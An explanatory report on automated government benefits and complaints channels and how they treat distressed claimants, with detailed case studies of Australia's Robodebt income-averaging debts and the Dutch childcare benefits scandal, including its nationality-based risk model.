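# Automated Government Benefits and Complaints Channels and the Handling of Distressed Citizens

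## What automated benefits and complaints channels are, and what distress means in them

Automated benefits and complaints channels are the letter systems, websites, chatbots and voice lines through which people claim public money, repay it and object to decisions about it without dealing with staff. Governments built them to cope with volume and to save money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, takes 36 million phone calls a year, according to the UK Parliament's transcript of a February 2025 hearing. Most people on Universal Credit, the DWP's main payment for working-age people on low incomes, deal with it through a website. *Precarious Experiences* (Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa, 2024) puts their number at 5.6 million and reports on interviews with 11 of them and a survey of another 66 about using it. In Australia, human services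 take about a third of government spending, and *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) names efficiency and spending restraint as a key driver of automation.

A channel of this kind may or may not have automated decision-making behind it, meaning software that makes, or in effect settles, an official decision about a person. Carney's definition excludes software that helps an official to decide but includes software that effectively takes the official's place. Software can do this even when an official signs off on each decision, if the official approves whatever the screen shows. Watson and colleagues describe Universal Credit as having no automated decision-making outside fraud prevention, yet its claimants still do nearly everything through a website, and some wait days for a person to answer a typed message.

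### Four functions

People who discuss "AI in welfare" often don't distinguish between four jobs: deciding entitlement, raising and collecting debts, answering questions, and receiving complaints or appeals. These jobs use different technology and go wrong in different ways.

A scheme in Catalonia is an example of the first. A 2015 regional law requires energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to poor households that have stopped paying their bills. Working out which households qualify used to take five exchanges of data, three rounds of consent and a manual check. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, municipal staff now upload each month's list of customers in arrears. The software fetches each household's data, applies predefined rules and writes a pre-filled report for the energy company. The same inputs always give the same answer. The OECD counts this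 as AI, though many engineers would call it a rules engine.

Language models can attempt the same job, though so far mostly in research. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated applicant until it has enough information to predict whether the person qualifies for a benefit. For a job-training scheme, for example, it might ask whether the person is working or was in foster care.

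Debt recovery differs because the agency contacts the person first. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software matched tax records against benefit records and sent out notices of overpayment that no official had checked. The software used fixed-rule arithmetic, one of the simplest forms of automation, and the arithmetic was wrong. The OECD argues for fixed rules on the grounds that people can follow and challenge their logic, but people can do this only if the agency shows them the logic, and Carney notes that the workings of Robodebt stayed secret. Agencies usually use statistical models a step earlier, to score claims and choose which ones to investigate, as the Dutch tax authority did with childcare benefit. The OECD (2025) lists fraud detection as one of three common uses of AI in social protection, alongside client support and back-office work.

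Most people picture these channels as a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, such as when the next payment is due or which form reports a change of address. *Conversational AI for Social Good (CAI4SG)* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual public-sector design, in which the bot guides people through predefined steps, handles routine enquiries and passes complicated cases to staff. Older bots use fixed rules to pick from scripted answers, while newer ones compose their replies with a language model. Researchers have studied the newer kind both for people applying for American food aid and for the caseworkers who serve them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers with factual questions when its answers were accurate. Accuracy matters more for claimants, who are less likely than caseworkers to spot a wrong answer.

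The fourth job, receiving complaints and appeals, is the least documented. If a woman writes that her payment is wrong and she cannot buy food, software may assign her letter to a queue before anyone reads it. The OECD reports that countries such as Austria, Canada, Finland and the United States use AI in their back offices for tasks such as classifying documents, directing incoming mail and calls, or picking out the claims that a recalculation is most likely to change. These are mostly tasks for statistical classifiers, which learn categories from past examples. Germany's Federal Employment Agency uses one to categorise the job adverts that employers send it, which number more than 100,000 a year and come in varied formats, and staff oversee the results. A classification error is more serious for a letter like hers, which may sit unread for weeks, than for a job advert.

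One person can pass through all four functions in a month, and an error in the first carries into the rest. In California, counties must send people a notice explaining any decision on their food aid. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this notice is often the only visible account of how the county applied the rules. Anyone who appeals has to argue against that account, so a vague or mistaken notice undermines the appeal.

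### Distress, vulnerability and urgency

Distress is an acute state of fear, despair or inability to cope, including thoughts of suicide. Vulnerability is a lasting or temporary circumstance that makes a person less able to deal with an agency or more likely to be harmed by it. A case is urgent when serious harm will follow unless somebody acts within hours or days.

Vulnerability, distress and urgency can occur separately, as three hypothetical people contacting a benefits agency show. The first has a long-standing mental illness, currently well controlled, and wants to report a new phone number. He is vulnerable, but he is not distressed and his request is not urgent. The second is healthy, employed and good with forms. She is in tears because she has just received a letter demanding a large sum that she does not owe, payable in three months. She is distressed, though nothing in her file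 would suggest it. The third is calm and has savings, but his case is urgent because he mistyped his bank details and his payment will go to a stranger tonight unless they are corrected.

A channel that looks for only one of these will misjudge the other two people. Checking for a flag on the file identifies the first man but misses the woman, while scanning for emotional language identifies her but misses the man with the wrong account number. The categories are firmly linked in one case. If the woman wrote that she was thinking of suicide, her case would be urgent at once, whatever the date on the letter.

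Agencies themselves have trouble with these words. In February 2025 Debbie Abrahams, chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, wrote to the minister to ask whether the DWP had a "definition" of vulnerability or only a "description". As Abrahams (2025) pointed out in *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants*, the department had used "description" in written evidence, but one of its directors had used "definition" in person. The difference matters to anyone building software, because a programmer can turn a definition into a test that a case passes or fails, whereas a description leaves the judgement to whoever is reading the file.

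The agency can also cause the distress it is trying to detect. At the hearing that prompted the letter, the MP Amanda Hack told officials that a sanction, a cut in payment for breaking a condition of the benefit, automatically makes a person more vulnerable. Neil Couling, a DWP director general, replied that Parliament had provided for sanctions, that staff use their discretion before imposing one, and that hardship loans are available afterwards. That is a fair statement of the law, but a vulnerability check done before the sanction is out of date once the money stops. Abrahams later went beyond sanctions, saying her committee had heard evidence that the process of dealing with the DWP "too often led to mental distress" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee calls for statutory duty on DWP to safeguard vulnerable claimants*). This testimony doesn't show how often that happens,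 but it is reason enough not to assume that all distress begins before people deal with the agency.

### Why a benefits agency is unlike a shop

Much of the technology in these channels comes from retail and banking, as does the habit of calling people customers. Someone who gets a useless answer from a shop's chatbot can buy elsewhere, and the shop may notice the lost sale. Universal Credit claimants have no other provider, and they risk a sanction if they don't reply to messages or keep appointments. Because a bad channel doesn't lose the agency any business, the agency has to learn about problems in other ways, mainly through complaints and appeals.

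The payment may also be all the money a person has. One participant in the study by Watson and colleagues wrote that a payment on time could decide whether someone eats or loses their home. Abrahams told the Commons, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th May 2025* (2025), that the DWP serves some of the most vulnerable people in society, who rely on benefits as their main income. Her committee's predecessor had opened its inquiry in July 2023 primarily because of concerns that poor safeguarding had contributed to claimants' deaths, including by suicide.

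The DWP also has powers to collect debts that a shop lacks. A shop that believes a customer owes it £800 must ask for the money and, if that fails, sue. If a person does not repay the DWP voluntarily, it can already deduct the debt from their benefits, or from their wages through their employer. Until recently it needed a court order to recover money from people who had neither, and the DWP (2025) counted 885,000 debtors in January 2024 who were off benefits and not repaying. An Act of December 2025 lets it order a bank to pay it from such a person's account. New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026) reported in June that the powers had arrived. According to the ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the debt measures commenced that month, but the supporting regulations were not due until October and the department had issued no orders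 by 21 September.

The new power has safeguards. The DWP must tell the person first and invite a response, the law caps regular deductions, and the person can appeal to a tribunal. The department also promises checks on affordability and vulnerability, and the DWP draft code of practice calls the power a last resort. The department expects to request fewer than 20,000 orders a year. An affordability check can draw on bank statements, so it protects even someone who has stopped opening letters, but the invitation to respond and the right of appeal depend on the person reading an official notice, understanding it and answering in time.

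### Administrative burden

The effort and strain of this reading, understanding and answering are called administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide it into three kinds of cost in *Administrative Burden*. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of control over one's affairs.

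Universal Credit claimants described all three. Some could not tell what the different parts of the website did, or found that the form for reporting a change had no option that fitted theirs. To send evidence, they had to request an upload link in writing, and each link took only one file. The service alerts claimants to new messages but typically doesn't say what they are about, and one claimant reported becoming "really anxious" every time. The study had 77 participants, some of whom the researchers found through social media and a paid survey site, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It does show that the burden came partly from design, since no law requires one link per file.

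Carney notes that later writers have added the burden of correcting an error, which is heavy in debt cases. To disprove a debt, a person must find old payslips and learn the rules well enough to see the mistake, all while under threat.

Moynihan and colleagues accept that burden often serves a legitimate purpose, such as checking that money goes to the right people. Some economists go further with the "ordeal" argument, which holds that hassle is a useful filter because only those who really need the benefit will put up with it. But the people who drop out are often ones who do need it. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, call the evidence for the filter mixed and cite a study of the closure of local Social Security offices in the United States. After the closures, applications from eligible people fell, most sharply among people with moderately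 severe disabilities, less education and relatively low incomes.

Christensen and colleagues explain this through executive functions, the mental abilities that let people plan, keep to a task, catch their own errors and stay calm when something goes wrong. Poverty, illness and old age make people more likely to need the state but also tend to weaken these abilities, which Christensen and colleagues call a catch-22. In one study they cite, low-income people did worse on reasoning and self-control tests after imagining a large car-repair bill. In another, Indian sugarcane farmers scored better just after the harvest than just before it. Depression, anxiety and physical pain have similar effects. The paper illustrates its model but does not test it, and it notes that research on dealings with the state had not yet examined executive functioning directly, so there is better evidence about who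 drops out than about why.

According to the same paper, missed deadlines, half-finished forms and angry replies are what one would expect from a person whose capacity has run out, but caseworkers easily mistake them for laziness. This is a warning for anyone who designs rules for software. A good caseworker might at least wonder why a deadline was missed, but a database records it the same way whether the person was in hospital or could not be bothered, and the program will stop the payment if that is its next rule.

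Automation can also lighten the load. Before the Catalan system, more than half of eligible households were thought to be missing out, largely because of the procedure. The OECD reports that the simpler process has reduced the shortfall, but gives no later figure. Christensen and colleagues themselves recommend enrolling people automatically from data the state already holds, and paying for human helpers where the process cannot be simplified.

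Before launching such a channel, an agency decides which people are exempt from it and should deal with staff from the start. For everyone else, it has to detect distress, respond without making matters worse, and hand distressed people over to staff who have the authority to act. If the decision that brought someone to the channel may be wrong, the agency pauses it and repairs the damage. A software mistake has probably affected many other people too, so somebody must watch for patterns across complaints, appeals and deaths. The agency can have strong reasons to overlook such a pattern, especially when the scheme is saving money, so it must also submit to outside oversight.

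## Robodebt: how automated debt letters harmed benefit recipients

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover benefit payments from people whose tax records suggested they had earned more than they declared. It ran from 2015 to 2019 under several official names. The Department of Human Services operated it through Centrelink, the national benefits service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it for almost a year. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the overview of the inquiry's report, which is reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

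### From tax record to online portal

Australian benefit payments depend on fortnightly earnings, so recipients declare their earnings every fortnight. But employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a whole year, or over whatever part of it they chose to state. Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

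Robodebt made the same comparison without an officer reviewing the results. Human Services planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years, almost entirely online, and later added more years. A discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, but the planners seem to have assumed that so many discrepancies must conceal a great deal of unrecovered debt. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, the 20,000 or so files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

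The software could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name correctly. An officer checking the file might have caught this, but Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes a Centrelink whistleblower's report in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The government publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

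When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the person a letter, or a message to their online government account, giving the employer's figure and telling them to respond online. An officer making this contact would have known whether anyone answered, but the automated notices went to the address on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. In 2015 Human Services tested the process on 2,600 people in two pilots, with staff doing by hand what the portal would later do. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The scheme went ahead anyway, and when a person did not respond, the software moved on to the next step.

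People who logged on saw the employer's name, a period and a total, and could confirm the total or enter a different one. Some confirmed it because it was their correct income for the year. The portal did not warn them that the software would then spread that total evenly across the period and might raise a debt based on the result. An officer going through the same figures with them could have asked when they had worked. Nobody had tested the screens on users before the full launch in September 2016. People had trouble uploading their evidence, and the portal sometimes went down.

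### Income averaging

Income averaging means dividing a person's pay for a period equally among the fortnights in it. The software did this whenever someone did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure, or failed to explain the difference.

In this simplified example, benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight; the real rules have more thresholds. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

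| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | A$450 |

Averaged earnings of A$1,000 are A$900 over the threshold, and half of that is A$450, so the false debt is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. Human Services also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. This would raise the demand to A$6,435. The annual total is right, but averaging has moved half of her wages into months when she had none. Because she claimed nothing while she was working, the lower averaged earnings in that half of the year do not reduce the debt.

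Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court. Amato told the Commission, in evidence quoted by The Conversation, that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment for the other six. It was obvious to her that the debt was wrong, because the software had averaged her income over all twelve months.

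Averaging income within exact dates reported by an employer would avoid this mistake, but employers did not have to report any period more precise than the tax year. Exact dates would not have helped casual workers, whose hours can change from week to week. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the simplified rule, someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50 of benefit over the two fortnights. If their income is averaged to A$100 a fortnight, they lose nothing.

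Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. The method almost never produced the right figure, although some of the differences may have been small and some of the people affected may still have owed money. The Social Security Act 1991 required the right figure because it tied benefit to actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the weeks when they had no money.

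### The reversed burden of proof

An agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden, so the person had to disprove the department's figure or owe the money. When critics objected, officials replied that they used income averaging only as a "last resort", after giving the person a chance to supply better information.

This defence is weak because a failure to reply is not evidence of a steady wage. People failed to reply because they had moved, had stopped checking their online account, did not understand the letter, or thought that their dealings with Centrelink were long over. None of these reasons shows how much they earned in a given fortnight. Human Services also had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, which recipients did not, so the scheme shifted the work of proving income to the people less able to do it. The penalty required a finding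 that the person had failed to report income, and the department appears to have inferred this from the averaged debt itself.

### Collecting the money

Under the older process, an officer examined the evidence before any debt was raised. In the first online version of Robodebt, the software could raise a debt without an official considering whether it was real. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through that version.

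If people still receiving benefits did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice, the system automatically withheld part of each payment. Former recipients who did not respond could be pursued by private debt collectors, who earned commission on what they recovered. Human Services required the collectors to warn people of the severe measures the department could take. Some people first learned of the debt when a collector called. The department could also issue a garnishee notice, which ordered the tax office to hand over a debtor's refund or a bank to hand over their savings. According to Self Employed Australia, software generated the vast majority of these notices, which left little room for an official to ask how losing the money would affect the person. The department could also stop some debtors from leaving the country.

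Part of this system predated Robodebt. In 2011, a Labor government announced that it would automate the seizure of tax refunds from former recipients who had no repayment arrangement, according to a passage of the Commission's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2023). Robodebt added many unproven debts to the system.

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that she then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter.

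### How the channel caused distress

Human Services deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters. Staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" expected this to force people to respond online, and officers who took calls had instructions to direct people back to the website. The projected savings depended on people using the website. The designers did not consult any welfare organisation about how a demand for thousands of dollars might affect people who were ill or poor, or who could not use the internet.

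Recipients then had to find their payslips. The department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, but the scheme went back five years or more. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Some recipients had left on bad terms or were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Commission received evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

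People who got through to Centrelink often found that staff could not explain the debt. The notices did not show how it had been calculated, and compliance officers themselves struggled with the system. To cope with the calls, the department took on large numbers of temporary staff, many without the expertise to answer them. One man, a student in his early twenties when his letters came, told The Canberra Times that he had spent hours on the phone and "no one would listen".

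Recipients told the Commission that they felt vilified and worn down. Ministers had added to the stigma by failing to distinguish fraud from honest overpayment. Fraud accounted for less than 0.1% of cases, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*, while honest mistakes were hard to avoid when people's pay periods did not line up with Centrelink's fortnights. Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, used information about recipients in the media to discourage public criticism, which the Commission judged an abuse of power.

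Some witnesses said that the stress of a debt demand had made them consider suicide. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. It was confident that there had been more, and it attributed some deaths to the despair that the scheme caused. Services Australia, as Human Services is now called, could not say how many there had been, and the Commission accepted that it was difficult to see how anyone could count them reliably. Vulnerability markers, which were meant to get people help from staff, gave little protection, and the file of Rhys Cauzzo, one of those who died, lacked a marker that it should have had.

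Frontline staff also suffered. They told the Commission that their workloads had grown, that callers were more distressed, and that they felt unprepared for people who talked about self-harm or suicide. Some feared they were giving wrong advice or making wrong decisions. One had heard suicide attempts over the phone and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. The Commission did not assume that every employee had similar experiences.

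Most of this evidence is testimony, which can show what kinds of harm happened, and how, but not what share of recipients suffered each kind. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, did its own study, citing a "dearth of empirical research" on the scheme's impact.

### Scale and cost

Counts of the people affected range from 381,000 to more than 500,000, largely because they cover different groups. The lowest counts people due refunds, which totalled A$746 million, and leaves out anyone who disproved a debt or had not yet paid. The New Daily (2023) reported that Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, spoke of 433,000 victims. The extra 52,000 are probably people who had debts calculated by averaging their income but had paid nothing. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives "more than 500,000 victims", which may include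 people who received a letter but never a debt. The refund count is the most reliable of the three for financial harm, but it understates how many people the scheme distressed, since disproving a debt could take weeks of worry.

The government also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. This may include the money it refunded, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

There is no reliable error rate for the debt letters. Human Services announced that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate, but that figure counts only the people who ended up with no debt. Many of the false debts were among the 80%, in cases where people had not replied or could not find their payslips. Under a later version of the scheme, about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up with no debt.

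Between 2014–15 and 2021–22, the government budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.772 billion. The Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of that, and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind. The net loss was about A$565 million, a figure the government accepted. That figure covers only public money, not the time recipients spent looking for payslips.

### The Amato case

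Tribunal members had been cancelling averaged debts since 2016, but each decision applied to only one person, and the Department of Human Services kept averaging. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on the practice. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department then used other evidence to recalculate the debt to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

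Amato filed a second challenge that June. In September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt or its amount without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. Another legal opinion, in October, was that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Amato's case was formally settled shortly afterwards, with the Federal Court declaring that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

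The government had already given up averaging when the court confirmed its end, through a settlement rather than a contested trial. The declaration concerned evidence rather than software, so data matching remained possible, as did averaging where other evidence, such as the person's own confirmation, showed that pay had been regular. A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. The government promised refunds in May 2020 and closed the scheme that June. Compensation continued for years, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a bill that would exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax.

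### Was automation to blame?

The Commission concluded that the automation used at the outset, by removing the human element, was "a key factor in the harm it did". The change in volume supports this, since officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year and the software, at its height, sent 20,000 letters a week. No department could have made that many unproven demands with its existing staff, and officers who spoke to recipients would quickly have heard that the figures were wrong.

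Others blame the politicians and managers who chose the method. Lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and it included an assurance to ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission described a powerful drive for savings at the time, with officials under intense pressure to "just get it done".

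Later findings support part of this explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Commission examined six people's conduct at particular moments, so its findings cannot establish what caused the harm as a whole.

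Scott Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argues that income averaging was a longstanding practice. He has an obvious interest in the question, but averaging did exist before Robodebt. According to the Commission, officers had seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result believable. Robodebt made averaging the default for anyone who did not prove the result wrong.

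In two periods the department used the averaging rule with less automation, which comes close to testing the competing explanations. From July 2015, before the portal existed, staff ran a manual version that relied on the tax data when people did not respond, and the use of averaging rose sharply. In 2017, after the public outcry, Tudge had a manual step added before any averaged debt was raised. Over the next three financial years, the department used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. The earlier figure of 76% is a share of people rather than calculations, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but averaging remained routine with an official involved.

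On this evidence, most of the blame for the false debts lies with the averaging rule and the people who adopted it against legal advice and then defended it. Automation multiplied those debts and made them much harder to dispute. The two causes are hard to separate completely because the department automated the work to meet the savings target. But requiring an official to approve each debt would not have been enough to fix Robodebt, because the officials who returned to the process in 2017 still applied the same rule.

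## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: how small errors led to full repayment

While Australia was sending Robodebt letters, the Dutch tax authority was ordering parents to repay years of childcare benefit, often because of a small unpaid bill or a missing document. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The debts were so large because of how officials interpreted the law. The algorithm that accounts of the scandal often begin with was discriminatory and unlawful, but it only selected whose claims staff would check.

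### An advance paid on an estimate

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' costs for registered childcare, with the share depending on their income. The social affairs ministry set the rules, and Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, was responsible for paying and reclaiming the money.

Parents estimated their income and childcare costs for the coming year, and the office paid them an advance based on these estimates, with few checks. Michiel van Nispen, the MP who chaired the second of two parliamentary inquiries into the affair, objected when presenting its report that this put the financial risk of a mass process on ordinary people (Van Nispen, 2024). Parents also had to pay the rest of the childcare bill themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements. Until 2011 the office's computer system was so poor that the office checked claims only after paying them,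 sometimes five years later.

Any benefit paid on an estimate needs correcting afterwards. A parent who earns more than she expected has received too much and can fairly be asked to repay the difference, but parents in the scandal had to repay far more than that.

### All or nothing

If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole contribution, the office set her benefit for the year to zero. It then applied Article 26 of the general benefits law, under which a person owed "the entire amount of the recovery". Because her benefit was now zero, she had to repay everything she had received.

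Article 26 made parents liable for the whole amount being recovered but did not set that amount. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, examined the case at the Dutch parliament's request. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) calls the law rigid but treats the all-or-nothing approach as the authorities' choice among possible readings of it.

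Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000. The state advances €10,000 and the parent owes the other €2,000, but she has proof of paying only €1,700. One proportionate rule would let her keep 97.5% of the benefit, because €11,700 of the €12,000 cost was covered.

| | Proportionate rule | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advance received | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Benefit she may keep | €9,750 | €0 |
| Amount to repay | €250 | €10,000 |

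A gap of €300 produces a debt of €10,000, forty times the debt under the proportionate rule. The office could reclaim benefits from the past five years, so a parent who made the same mistake every year would owe €50,000. The Venice Commission mentions real cases in which parents had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years in full.

The gap was not always the parent's doing. Some childcare organisations advertised "free childcare", and parents who signed up did not know that the law obliged them to contribute. In August 2013 civil servants told the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full recovery seemed a very heavy punishment for these parents. This warning appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, whose title means "unprecedented injustice". (The Tweede Kamer is the Dutch House of Representatives.)

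A hardship clause would have let officials depart from the rule in cases like these. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it needed a routine process, which exceptions would disrupt. Parliament passed the law with only a narrow clause about the treatment of people's assets. Dutch administrative law has a general principle of proportionality, but the highest administrative court held until October 2019 that the benefits law left no room to apply it.

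### The hunt for fraud

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The gang had claimed rent and healthcare benefits, but the crackdown that followed also covered childcare benefit. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it earned the money back every year by reducing incorrect payments. According to the Tweede Kamer, its managers used that target to guide their decisions until 2019.

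The tax authority also set up a team to pursue the organisers of fraud, who it believed were often childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the tax authority stopped the benefits of every parent who used it, sometimes suddenly and mid-year, before anyone had examined their individual cases. The team assumed that 80% of the parents were "bad" and 20% "good". In the best-known case, CAF 11, officials eventually found no fraud. These investigations started from tips about agencies, so they could ruin families the risk model had never selected.

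### What the risk model did

About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, far too many for staff to check by hand. So from April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a risk-classification model to choose which new or changed applications staff should examine. The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

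The office trained the model on past applications it considered correct or incorrect. Each month the model compared applications with these examples, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. It gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and the office said that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The score estimated the risk that an application was wrong, not that the applicant was lying. Staff could not see which indicators had produced the score. They knew only that the software had picked the file, and in an office looking for fraud they could easily take that as grounds for suspicion.

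One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not by enough on its own to get anyone selected. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, so nationality has some bearing on a claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so a French mother living lawfully in Utrecht would have got the same mark as someone with no right to stay. The regulator could confirm from the records that the office used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said its use began in 2013. The office dropped it after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

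The regulator found no indicator for dual nationality in the model, which treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. News reports often say otherwise. NL Times, for example, lists dual nationality as a reason for suspicion, and Dutch News reports that the tax authority admitted 11,000 people faced extra scrutiny because of it. That scrutiny probably came from staff, who looked up applicants' nationalities during fraud investigations.

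The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the tax authority had broken privacy law in three ways: storing Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory as well. The junior finance minister accepted these conclusions in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Nextens reported that the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

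### What officials and the rules did

An official, not the model, examined each selected application and decided what to do. New applicants waited for their first payment in the meantime. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of these cases. This rate doesn't establish that the model was accurate, because under such strict rules staff could find something to correct in many honest families' paperwork.

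The benefits office later investigated whether people selected by the model had fared worse than others. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit amount was high.

| Sampled childcare applications | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
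|---|---|---|
| Staff phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff flagged the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The state later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row excludes 100 people in each group whom the researchers picked because they were recognised victims. Among the rest, the two groups were almost equally likely to be victims. The group selected by the model got somewhat more calls and reminders, but also more flags for future checks. The office concluded that there was no sign that people were treated more harshly after the model selected them.

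The office conducted this study itself, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases in which the benefit had been stopped, reduced, left unchanged or raised. The sample can therefore show whether staff followed similar procedures, but not whether people selected by the model lost their benefit more often. Both groups also consisted of people the office already regarded as risky.

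Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute the severity of the checks to the model. The model selected who faced them, and it did so unfairly. An analysis in 2022 found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were often among those selected. An indicator labelled "age-BSN", after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect, so deleting the nationality field would not have been enough to fix the problem.

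### The label of intent or gross negligence

Parents with large debts could normally ask for a payment plan that fitted their income. If the office decided they had acted with intent or gross negligence, they instead had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the parent in the example, that would be €417 a month on a one-year debt and €2,083 a month on a five-year debt. If she could not pay, the tax authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

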